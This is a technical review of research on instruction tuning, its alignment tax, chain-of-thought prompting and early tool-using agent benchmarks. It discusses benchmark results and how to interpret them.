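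InstructGPT improved more at following instructions than at avoiding toxic output in general. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, and about as many when the prompt didn't mention respect. When told to produce biased output, it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

The appendix also gives scores on ordinary language benchmarks. Each cell below shows the 175-billion-parameter model's score without examples in the prompt, then its score with them. The scales differ between tests, but higher is always better.

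| Test | GPT-3 | Fine-tuned on demonstrations | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 78.1 / 79.1 | 75.3 / 74.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 64.3 / 69.8 | 57.7 / 65.9 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic on a passage) | 27.5 / 35.3 | 15.8 / 35.9 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
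| French to English translation | 38.9 / 39.9 | 36.9 / 35.1 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 74.0 / 79.8 | 65.4 / 77.9 | 68.3 / 65.4 | 73.1 / 78.8 |
| RTE (whether a conclusion follows from a passage) | 56.3 / 61.4 | 57.0 / 70.0 | 70.4 / 71.1 | 66.8 / 76.5 |
| SST (positive or negative sentiment) | 89.8 / 94.4 | 90.7 / 93.6 | 92.0 / 94.4 | 90.0 / 93.8 |

The alignment tax is largest in the RLHF column. Without examples in the prompt, the model lost about 21 points on SQuADv2, 15 on translation and 14 on DROP. Mixing in pretraining text recovered much of this and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, but translation and DROP stayed below GPT-3, as did SQuADv2 without examples. OpenAI also tried a simpler remedy on the smallest model, increasing the penalty on drift, but even 100 times the usual penalty didn't restore the SQuADv2 and DROP scores.

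Some of the alignment tax may be a loss of access to an ability rather than a loss of the ability itself. On DROP, InstructGPT scored 12 points below GPT-3 without examples in the prompt but only 2 points below with them, so the ability was apparently still there. Longer answers may explain the larger gap, because the score measures how closely the output matches a target such as "25 to 44", and a chatty sentence containing the right answer loses marks. Even with examples, the version trained by RLHF alone stayed far below GPT-3 on translation and SQuADv2, and those losses are harder to explain this way.

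The smaller models give an even clearer case of easier access. With examples in the prompt, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 93.0% on sentiment and its InstructGPT version scored 92.3%, so GPT-3 could already recognise sentiment before tuning. Without examples, GPT-3 scored 61.6% and InstructGPT scored 90.1%.

The exception is RTE, where InstructGPT beat GPT-3 by about 15 points even when both had examples. This suggests that tuning may have improved the underlying skill. RTE has only 277 questions, so the true gain could easily be several points larger or smaller. Winograd has 104 questions, so each one is worth about a point.

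### Does light training simply unlock ability?

OpenAI's "unlocks" remark rests mainly on how little compute the training used. But OpenAI's comparison with FLAN and T0 suggests that different kinds of light training don't work equally well, which one might not expect if such training only unlocks what is already there.

FLAN, from Google, and T0, from an open research collaboration, were earlier instruction-tuning projects. Both took public datasets for academic language tasks, rewrote the examples as instructions and trained a model on the mixture. Such training had consistently improved performance on tasks left out of the mixture as well. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on roughly a million examples from each collection. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 version in 79%. Both versions did about as well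 as GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix.

The researchers' explanation illustrates task fit. Academic datasets tend to cover classification and question answering because a program can mark the answers, but those tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Training that resembled customers' requests therefore helped most with those requests. InstructGPT also had an advantage in this comparison because its training and test prompts came from the same source. FLAN and T0 might well have looked better on the academic tasks themselves.

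A general tendency to follow instructions carried over to French and code, but the quality of the answers still depended on what the training data covered. Light training can bring out some of a model's existing abilities more than others.

### GPT-3.5 and its new base

The models that made instruction tuning famous, including the one behind ChatGPT, did not descend directly from the GPT-3 of 2020. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, trace the family from OpenAI's documentation:

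| Model | Starting point | Added training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3) | None | Pretraining |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | Fine-tuning on answers written by people, and on model outputs to which labellers gave full marks |
| code-davinci-002 | A descendant of GPT-3, with few details published | Training on text and billions of lines of public code |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | The same kind of fine-tuning as text-davinci-001 |
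| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | RLHF |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | Optimisation for chat |

A user who moved from davinci to text-davinci-002 in 2022 got a new base model and instruction tuning at the same time, so any improvement could have come from either. The instruction models text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 had no reinforcement learning. OpenAI mentioned in a footnote to its InstructGPT announcement that the models it offered customers used a slightly different method from the published one.

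Ye and colleagues tested six of these models on nine language tasks, using 21 datasets. The tasks included classifying sentiment, answering questions about a passage, finding names in text and labelling parts of speech. They found that RLHF brought little improvement. On most tasks text-davinci-003 performed about as well as text-davinci-002, and it did worse at classifying sentiment and at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

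Even the fine-tuning before RLHF had mixed effects. Text-davinci-002 was better than its base model, code-davinci-002, at judging whether two sentences match and at working out what pronouns refer to. On other tasks it was similar or worse, particularly when the prompt contained examples. In one test, the models had to identify opinions about particular features in laptop reviews. With three examples in the prompt, code-davinci-002 scored 97.0%, while the models tuned from it scored 85.4% (text-davinci-002), 85.9% (text-davinci-003) and 90.8% (gpt-3.5-turbo).

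Ye and colleagues tested davinci and code-davinci-002 on only 100 samples per dataset, which weakens these comparisons. The margin of error is about 10 points either way for a model that gets half the questions right, and about 3 points for one that gets 97% right. The gap on the laptop reviews is therefore probably real, but many smaller gaps between the base models and the tuned ones could be chance. The finding about RLHF is more secure because they tested text-davinci-002 on up to 1,000 samples per dataset and text-davinci-003 on every sample. But the nine tasks don't measure whether RLHF made answers more useful to people, which was its purpose.

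Resistance to small changes in the input barely improved in any of these models. When laptop reviews were altered to reverse the opinion in question, gpt-3.5-turbo fell from about 90% to 54% with three examples in the prompt, and text-davinci-003 fell from 86% to 59%.

Ye and colleagues also tested how well davinci handled instructions by giving it no examples and removing the word "Answer", which normally ended their prompts. The share of outputs that contained a usable answer fell sharply on most datasets, in some cases to almost nothing. They conclude that davinci lacked the ability to understand instructions. But the test illustrates access at least as well, because davinci could do several of these tasks when a single word at the end of the prompt made an answer the natural continuation.

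### Did code training produce step-by-step reasoning?

The widely read blog post *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?* (Fu, Peng and Khot, December 2022) attributed the step-by-step reasoning of the GPT-3.5 models to training on code. This is plausible, since a program breaks a problem into small steps that depend on earlier ones. If it is right, the ability came from the new base model and not from instruction tuning.

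The idea that training on code improved reasoning is still only a hypothesis. code-davinci-002 was trained on far more code than the original GPT-3, but OpenAI hasn't published what else changed. The newer model may also have been trained on more text, on better text or for longer, and any of these could have improved reasoning. Isolating the effect of code would take two models that differ only in whether their pretraining included code, and OpenAI never released such a pair for the GPT-3.5 family.

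The results of Ye and colleagues are some indirect evidence that the new base mattered. On most tasks, text-davinci-001 did worse than every model except davinci, although it had the same kind of instruction tuning as text-davinci-002. However, most of those tasks require little step-by-step reasoning, and the new base could be better for reasons other than training on code.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) compared models from many companies and found that instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, meaning the prediction of ordinary text. The loss makes sense, because tuning shifts a model away from predicting web pages. The gain in reasoning is again harder to attribute to tuning, because the models aren't matched pairs that differ only in tuning.

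### Growth rates of ten abilities

If instruction tuning only made existing abilities easier to access, more of it should stop helping once the model reliably follows requests, whereas any abilities it teaches should keep improving as the training data grows. In *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023) examined this for ten abilities. They tuned Chinese versions of LLaMA, Meta's open model, with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. Each training set had the same number of examples for every ability, and that number ranged from 1 to 1,000 across sets.

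Code generation, biology and history kept improving with more data and larger models. Creative writing improved early and then levelled off. Ethics and role-play stayed flat regardless of the amount of data or the size of the model, and the researchers suggest that abilities like these may need other methods, such as RLHF. Scores also rose on professional exams for teachers, doctors and urban planners, which the training data didn't cover, so some of the improvement carried over.

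The different growth rates count against the idea that tuning releases every ability at once, but they are weaker evidence about writing than they seem. For open-ended tasks, Song and colleagues took a good answer and made corrupted versions of it, some with altered details and some that read well but ignored the instruction. A model scored a point if it assigned the good answer a higher probability than every corrupted version, so the test didn't measure the model's own writing. Creative writing scores may have levelled off because the models could already tell the good answers from the corrupted ones, even if their own writing was still improving.

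The study also provides little evidence about the start of tuning, because even its smallest training set contained one example of every ability. Ten examples might be enough to show a model that it should answer requests. A flat line for role-play could therefore mean that tuning never improved it, or that the first few examples had already brought out all the ability the model had. Abilities that depend on academic knowledge benefited most from a larger model, as expected if that knowledge comes from pretraining.

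### Can a base model's scores predict its tuned scores?

If tuning mostly improves access, a base model with good examples in its prompt should succeed and fail at roughly the same tasks as its tuned version. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) gave Llama 3 70B, before any tuning, the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". It produced 12, having picked up from the two examples that it should add one to each sum. The researchers argue that examples point a base model towards the relevant patterns from its training, and that instruction tuning lets a plain request do the same.

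Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) tested the idea on a larger scale in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*. They instruction-tuned 90 models from LLaMA-2 and Mistral bases, using FLAN-style data. They then compared the tuned models, given no examples, with the base models, given correct examples. The two sets of scores were significantly correlated across tasks. On reasoning tasks unlike those in the tuning data, the tuned models solved nothing that the base models couldn't solve with examples. Both kinds of model also did worse when the researchers translated the prompts into Scottish Gaelic or replaced informative labels such as "Premise" with "Input 1".

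Like the benchmark correlations, this correlation doesn't show how much each score rose. The tuned models solved no new tasks, which is better evidence, but that result comes from a handful of reasoning tasks and from models with at most 13 billion parameters. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining limits what tuned models can solve. The experiment can't establish that, especially for models with much heavier post-training.

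Tuning looks better in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests knowledge of real-world statistics. In every model family, the tuned version did at least as well overall as its base. Scores rose from zero on a number of tasks and fell on a few. Some of the rises from zero, which look like new abilities, may only reflect a better answer format.

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, gave base models more help and got quite different results. They gave 16 models, with up to a trillion parameters, 20 attempts at every problem (pass@20). On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 95.4% with worked examples in the prompt, and the tuned version solved 91.5%. On MedCalc, which tests medical calculations, the base version of Kimi K2 scored 76.2% and the tuned version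 70.1%. The tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored slightly higher than their base versions on MedCalc.

These pairs aren't fully matched, because the base and tuned models made their 20 attempts in different ways. Each attempt by a base model started with a different word or word fragment, which forced some variety. The tuned models sampled at random, so their attempts may have been more alike and less likely to include a right answer. Some results are also hard to believe. Without worked examples, the tuned Llama 3 70B solved only about 58% of GSM8K problems in 20 attempts, which looks more like a problem with prompting or marking than a loss of mathematical ability. In the MedCalc results, two different base models with 3 billion parameters have identical scores in six of seven categories, which suggests a copying error.

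The marking program made a large difference too. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than the tuned version under one program, but only 0.8 points higher under another. Even so, tuning helped a small model far more than a large one on this test, and the choice of program is unlikely to explain that gap. A Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters rose from 29.0% to 67.2%, while Kimi K2, with a trillion, went from 93.8% to 94.2%. Kimi K2's base version had almost no room to improve. The small model's 38-point gain remains even with 20 attempts, so it is hard to attribute to reliability alone. Modern instruction data is far more extensive than InstructGPT's and often includes a lot of maths, so the small model may well have learned something new from it.

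## Chain-of-thought prompting: which problems it helped

Unlike instruction tuning, prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so if a model solves a problem only when asked to write out its reasoning, the improvement can't come from further training. In 2021 and 2022, researchers found that written reasoning could more than triple a model's score on some maths tests. The gains were largest on problems that take several steps, each depending on the last, and small or absent on most others.

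### Why written steps help

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running the text so far through a fixed number of layers of calculation to choose each one. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues argued in *Show Your Work* (2021) that this partly explains why models were bad at long calculations. A model that has to answer immediately gets no more computation for a hard problem than for an easy one. If it writes intermediate results first, it can spread the calculation over many passes through the layers and use the earlier results, which are now part of the text it processes.

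Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a word problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. When the model had to give the answer straight away, it wrote 27. When the prompt included a similar problem with the reasoning written out, the model wrote:

1. The cafeteria had 23 apples and used 20, so 23 − 20 = 3.
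2. It bought 6 more, so 3 + 6 = 9.

By the time the model had to produce the answer, it had already written "3 + 6" and only had to add two small numbers. Without the steps, it had to work out which operations to use, subtract, keep track of the 3 and add the 6 before writing anything.

Reasoning steps need useful content to improve a model's answers. Wei and colleagues tested several substitutes for them on LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. It solved 6.5% of GSM8K's school maths problems with ordinary examples in the prompt and 14.3% with examples that showed reasoning. When it wrote a row of dots before answering, it solved 6.4%, so extra computation alone didn't help, though this is a weak test because nobody had trained the model to use dots for calculating. When it gave its reasoning after the answer, it solved 6.1%, which counts against the idea that the examples merely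 bring out relevant knowledge. When it wrote only an equation before answering, it solved 5.4%, though equations did help on simpler problems.

### Scratchpads

In most of their experiments, Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate results in what they called a scratchpad, so their results aren't purely about prompting. They fine-tuned models with up to a billion parameters to add numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models that wrote out the carrying learned the task, while models trained on the answers alone failed at every size. The scratchpad models could also add some numbers of nine or ten digits, longer than any in their training.

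The models apparently had to write out the steps during the test to benefit from them. When models trained with a scratchpad were retrained to answer directly, the earlier training brought no significant benefit.

A larger model, with 137 billion parameters, was given four solved examples and no fine-tuning. It correctly evaluated 8.8% of polynomials when answering directly and 20.1% when using a scratchpad.

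The results were more mixed when models had to predict the output of real Python programs. The scratchpad version wrote down each line as it ran and the value of every variable afterwards. With only a few hundred training programs, it got 5.1% of tasks right, compared with 10.3% for direct answers. After training on about 17,000 more programs, the scratchpad version rose to 17.3% and the direct version fell to 5.1%. Further data brought the scratchpad version to 26.6%. However, the model trained on all this data was worse at the closely related skill of writing programs, solving 54% of those tasks compared with 62% for the original model.

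### Worked examples in the prompt

Wei and colleagues did without training entirely. For most of the maths tests, they put the same eight solved problems in the prompt and compared examples that gave only the answer with examples that also gave the reasoning. These are the results for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters:

| Test | Answers only | With reasoning | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
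|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 17.9% | 56.9% | 39.0 | 1.8 |
| MultiArith (word problems with several steps) | 42.2% | 94.7% | 52.5 | 3.2 |
| SingleOp (word problems with one step) | 94.1% | 94.1% | 0 | 0 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 25.2% | 35.8% | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| Joining the last letters of two words | 7.6% | about 99% | about 91 | over 7 |
| Working out a date | 49.0% | 65.3% | 16.3 | 0.7 |
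| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 80.5% | 95.4% | 14.9 | 1.6 |
| Choosing a robot's actions | 80.8% | 91.7% | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that combine facts) | 68.6% | 77.8% | 9.2 | 0.5 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 78.1% | 79.9% | 1.8 | 0.1 |

PaLM had little room to improve on SingleOp, so its result alone doesn't show that one-step problems are unaffected. LaMDA had more room but gained only 3 points on SingleOp, from 73.2% to 76.2%, while its MultiArith score rose from 7.6% to 44.9%.

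Chain of thought helped with sports questions as well as maths. In log-odds, the gain on the sports questions was nearly as large as on GSM8K. One question was whether a soccer player could have caught a screen pass in an American football championship. The model can answer by recalling which sport the player plays and which sport the championship belongs to, then comparing the two. By contrast, CommonsenseQA questions, such as where someone should go to be among people, take little working out.

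Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on CommonsenseQA from 79.5% to 73.5%, but raised it on GSM8K from 15.6% to 46.9%. Its base model, code-davinci-002, did better on GSM8K, rising from 19.7% to 63.1%, so instruction tuning doesn't explain why the tuned model could reason in steps. Whether training on code explains it is still an open question.

The wording of the examples could make a large difference. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it, LaMDA scored about 50% with ordinary examples, no better than guessing. When three researchers each wrote their own reasoning for the same examples, it scored 99.6%, 77.5% and 71.4%. In another trial, two researchers failed to write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly. This is good evidence for the access reading.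 It also means that a failed prompt is only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

### Why small models gained less

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain of thought helps only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense. With chain of thought, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 4.9% to 4.1%.

But the size threshold isn't sharp, and it depends on the task. Chain-of-thought prompting tripled the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's score on GSM8K, from 9.6% to 29.9%. It raised even the 8-billion-parameter version's score on the sports questions, from 55.1% to 75.2%.

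A simple calculation explains much of the pattern. Suppose a model gets a single step right with probability s, a typical MultiArith problem takes two steps, and errors in the two steps are independent. A model that writes out both steps should then solve a share s² of the problems. If we use each model's score on one-step problems as s, the predictions for PaLM come out close to the real scores:

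| PaLM size (parameters) | One-step problems, answers only (s) | Predicted two-step score (s²) | MultiArith with reasoning | MultiArith, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 41.8% | 17.5% | 15.8% | 4.2% |
| 62 billion | 87.9% | 77.3% | 73.7% | 7.3% |
| 540 billion | 94.1% | 88.5% | 94.7% | 42.2% |

The prediction fits other models less well. A LaMDA model with 68 billion parameters had a predicted score of 13% but scored 32%. Still, the PaLM figures suggest that written reasoning mostly let the models combine single steps they could already do. The 8-billion-parameter model gained little because it got most of the single steps wrong.

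The same reasoning implies that long chains are fragile. At 90% accuracy per step, a model completes ten steps correctly only about 35% of the time, unless it notices and fixes its mistakes. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that scratchpads become hard to use reliably as they grow, and that nothing in the method checks that one step follows from the last or keeps alternative approaches open.

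### One sentence instead of examples

Eight worked examples in a prompt might teach a model something about how to solve the next problem. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples and added "Let's think step by step" before the answer. A second prompt then asked the model for its final answer. With text-davinci-002, the share of MultiArith problems solved rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, while the GSM8K score roughly quadrupled, from 10.4% to 40.7%. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM improved by a similar amount on GSM8K, from 12.5% to 43.0%.

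The sentence contains no mathematics, so the model must already have been able to do the individual steps. The sentence also worked better than eight ordinary examples, which raised text-davinci-002 only to 33.8% on MultiArith. Examples with reasoning worked better than the sentence, reaching 93.0%, so the sentence alone did not bring out all of the model's ability.

In Kojima and colleagues' 12 tests, chain-of-thought prompting raised scores on four of the six arithmetic tests, two symbol-manipulation tasks, and two logic tasks that involve working out dates and tracking shuffled objects. Scores barely moved on the two easiest arithmetic tests, which don't need several steps, and fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA. Kojima and colleagues suggested that simple prompts might bring out broad cognitive abilities, which is close to the joint-release reading, but their results support a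 narrower claim.

The gain on StrategyQA, an apparent exception, disappeared when the researchers used a different prompt to extract the answer. The score had risen from 12.7% to 54.8%, but with the new extraction prompt it was 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing should score about 50%, and the original 12.7% probably means that the marking program couldn't read most of the replies. With the new extraction prompt, the MultiArith score still rose from 22.7% to 79.3% with reasoning, so formatting can't explain the maths results.

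### A wider test of where it helps

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, provide the broadest evidence that chain-of-thought prompting produces large gains mainly in maths and logic, and much smaller gains on other tasks. They combined results from more than 100 papers, then ran their own comparison of 14 models on 20 datasets, with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning. The new experiments are a useful check on the published results, because researchers who propose a prompting method have some incentive to pick tests on which it works. Both sources of evidence showed the same pattern.

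Comparing benchmarks can be misleading because they also differ in difficulty and format. Sprague and colleagues avoided this problem in part of their study by dividing up a single benchmark, MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. They found that direct answers were almost as accurate as answers with reasoning unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign, which is a rough marker of questions that involve calculation. One physics question may therefore benefit from reasoning while another from the same exam doesn't, so "science" is too broad a category for describing what improved.

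They also found that much of the gain came from carrying out symbolic steps more accurately, although a symbolic solver, a program that works out the answer from a problem in formal notation, did better. The experiments of Wei and colleagues suggest that arithmetic errors were only part of the problem. PaLM's GSM8K score rose only from 56.9% to 58.6% when they used a calculator to redo the sums in its reasoning, so most of its remaining mistakes must have been in choosing the steps or understanding the question.

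### A shared skill or a shared need for steps?

Chain-of-thought prompting improved performance on tasks that look quite different from each other. Adding up apples, tracking a coin and joining letters might all depend on one general reasoning skill that the prompt brought out, or they might depend on different skills and share only the need to store an intermediate result.

If chain-of-thought prompting brought out a general skill, it should also help with abstract puzzles, in which the model has to find a rule from a few examples. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) tested this with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Alpaca-LoRA, a small open model. Overall, chain of thought didn't improve the results. GPT-3.5-turbo improved on two sets of puzzles, but all three models did worse on a multiple-choice version of one of them. This may be because written steps help a model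 apply a rule but do little to help it find one.

The shared need for several steps explains the gains better. It accounts for the flat results on one-step problems, the gain on sports questions and the close match between s² and PaLM's scores. It also explains why a category such as common sense can include both tasks that improved a lot and tasks that barely improved.

This suggests that task fit explains how widely the gains spread better than joint release does. Joint release is still partly right, because removing one obstacle did raise scores on several tasks at once, but only on tasks where the model could already do the separate parts.

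### What the gains were worth in compute

Davidson and colleagues used the PaLM results to estimate how much extra pretraining compute would have improved scores as much as chain-of-thought prompting did. On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter model with chain of thought beat the 540-billion-parameter model without it. All PaLM models trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one used about nine times as much compute, and the compute-equivalent gain was about 9. The gain was also about 9 on the sports questions and smaller on most other tests of maths and common sense.

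Their highest estimate, more than 67, comes from a letter-joining task. The 8-billion-parameter model scored about 18% with reasoning, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored 7.6% without it. But making PaLM 67 times larger raised the score without reasoning by only 5 points, so the estimate is high mainly because pretraining helped so little with this task.

Davidson and colleagues also warn that the larger PaLM models were trained on too little text for their size. Better-trained large models would have been harder to beat, so the PaLM figures probably overstate the gains.

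To check this, they turned to newer models from a 2023 study and got much smaller numbers. They drew a line through the scores of models with 52 billion and 175 billion parameters, plotted against the logarithm of size, and asked how large a model would need to be to match the smaller one with chain of thought. If chain of thought closes a fraction g of the gap between the two scores, the compute-equivalent gain is

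(175/52)^g ≈ 3.4^g

| Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Fraction of the gap closed (g) |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 2 | 0.57 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.7 | 0.44 |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| LogiQA (logic questions in ordinary language) | 1.3 | 0.22 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.2 | 0.15 |

The low figure for LogiQA suggests that calling a test "logic" isn't enough to predict a large gain. On AQuA, the only maths test in the set, chain of thought added more than 10 points at 175 billion parameters. AQuA's factor was still only 0.05, which would normally mean that chain of thought did serious harm. The factor is below 1 because the larger model did worse than the smaller one without reasoning, so the line slopes downwards.

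The drop from about 9 to between 1 and 2 therefore doesn't show that chain-of-thought prompting stopped working on newer models. Better training probably explains some of the drop, but the newer tests also contain far less maths, and the measurement failed on the one test where a large gain was most likely.

### What an explicit prompt adds now

By 2025, asking for step-by-step reasoning had become much less useful. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the request on recent models in *Prompting Science Report 2*. For models without special training in reasoning, it modestly improved average performance but made answers more variable, and could cause errors on questions the model would otherwise have answered correctly. Reasoning models benefited only marginally and took 20% to 80% longer to answer.

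One reason is that many models now write out their reasoning without being asked. Meincke and colleagues found that the prompt was more likely to help models that don't do this by default. In 2022, testing the prompt usually meant comparing answers without reasoning to answers with it. On a recent model, both answers may include reasoning, so a small difference doesn't mean that reasoning has stopped helping. To measure whether reasoning helps, researchers have to stop the model from writing any steps in one of the two conditions.

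## Early tool-using agents: why long tasks lagged

From late 2021, developers connected language models to search engines, calculators and other software, which let the models do things that written reasoning alone can't, such as look up a fact or run a program. They quickly improved at tasks that needed only one or two uses of these tools, but far less at long tasks, in which each step depends on the ones before. Much of this lag may arise because a small chance of error at each step adds up to a large chance of failure over many steps.

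### The agent loop

A language model can only write text, so an agent needs a scaffold to turn that text into actions. The two work in a loop:

1. The scaffold gives the model a description of the task and the current situation, such as part of a web page.
2. The model writes a command, such as a search query.
3. The scaffold carries out the command and returns the result as text.
4. The model uses the result to choose its next command, and the loop continues until the model gives an answer or reaches a limit.

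*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an early tool-using agent from OpenAI, gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with ten commands, including searching, following a link and quoting a passage. After each command, the model started again from a summary of its situation, so it could use earlier steps only if the summary included them. When it had collected enough passages, it wrote an answer that cited them.

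GPT-3 couldn't have used this browser without training because it didn't know the command format. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 6,000 examples of people answering questions in the same browser. GPT-3 could already understand a passage and compose an answer, so this training mostly let it apply those skills to a new source of information, as the access reading would predict.

The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one a reward model scored highest. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Labellers preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and a separate group preferred them to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Browsing was only part of the reason, since people also preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68%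 of the time. But on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, even the smallest WebGPT model, with 760 million parameters, gave truthful and informative answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### ReAct, Toolformer, plugins and Auto-GPT

ReAct, which researchers at Princeton and Google introduced in October 2022, added chain of thought to the loop. Between actions, the model wrote short notes on what it had learned and what to do next. A few examples in the prompt showed it the format. With Google's PaLM, the notes raised the best success rate in a text-based household game from 45% to 71%. On questions that combine facts from different Wikipedia articles, they raised accuracy only from 25.7% to 27.4%. Keeping track of a plan probably helped more in the game because it can take dozens of steps, while the questions take only a few.

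Meta's Toolformer, from February 2023, learned when to call a tool in the middle of ordinary text. Its developers had a model insert possible calls into text, ran them, and kept for training only those whose results made the next words easier to predict. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on facts, maths and dates. It also beat OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model, at answering questions, although Davidson and colleagues estimate that OPT had used seven times as much training compute. However, Toolformer made each call separately, so it couldn't pass one tool's output to another or try a better search after poor results.

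ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI announced in March 2023, gave ordinary users a model that could browse the web, run code and use other companies' services. Users had to choose the plugins themselves. Auto-GPT, an open-source program, was released the same month to great public excitement. It let GPT-4 choose its own tools and break a goal into subtasks.

### Tasks that people find easy

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tested both approaches on 466 questions that are simple for people but often tedious. One asks how many people a particular clinical trial enrolled, according to a US government website. A harder one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts and asks which member of one astronaut's training group spent the least time in space. Each question has a single short answer that a program can check.

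Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps. Level 2 questions need several tools and roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions may need any number of tools and steps.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Auto-GPT, using GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| Average time people took | 6.8 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 17.7 minutes |

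Plugins more than tripled GPT-4's scores at the first two levels. One question asks which city holds the Vietnamese specimens described in a 2010 paper. GPT-4 declined to answer without a browser, but with one it found the answer, Saint Petersburg, in a single search. However, the researchers chose the plugins for each question by hand, so these scores reflect what GPT-4 could do when people helped pick its tools well. Auto-GPT, which chose its own tools, did worse than plain GPT-4 at Level 2 and took 11.7 minutes per question there, slightly longer than people took. Neither Auto-GPT nor GPT-4 with plugins solved any of the 75 hardest questions.

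WebArena, a benchmark from July 2023, tested whether agents could complete tasks on websites. Its developers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system. They wrote 812 tasks and checked whether the agent produced the right answer or left the site in the right state. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.4% of the tasks, and people completed 78.2%.

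SWE-bench, from October 2023, uses 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. To solve one, a model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Claude 2, the best model in the first round of results, solved 1.96%. In that round, a search program selected some of the project's files and the model had to write the whole fix in one go without running anything, so it wasn't working as an agent.

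### Good exam results and a horizon of minutes

GPT-4 did much better on exams, scoring 86.4% on MMLU, compared with an estimated 89.8% for experts and 34.5% for people without special knowledge. Yet METR (2026) put its 50% time horizon at only about 3.5 minutes, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human expert about that long.

An exam is a series of short, separate tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, a mistake on one MMLU question has no effect on the next. METR's tasks also cover different subjects from MMLU, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. GPT-4's exam scores are therefore consistent with its results as an agent, but anyone who judged it by those scores would have expected a far better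 agent.

### How errors compound

The s² calculation that came close to PaLM's scores on two-step maths problems extends to longer tasks. If one failure ruins a task of n independent steps, the chance of success is sⁿ, where s is the reliability of each step. Over many steps, small differences in reliability become very large:

| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Number of steps with a 50% chance of success |
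|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

The last column comes from n = ln 0.5 / ln s, which is about 0.69/(1 − s) when s is close to 1. Halving the error rate, 1 − s, therefore roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete half the time.

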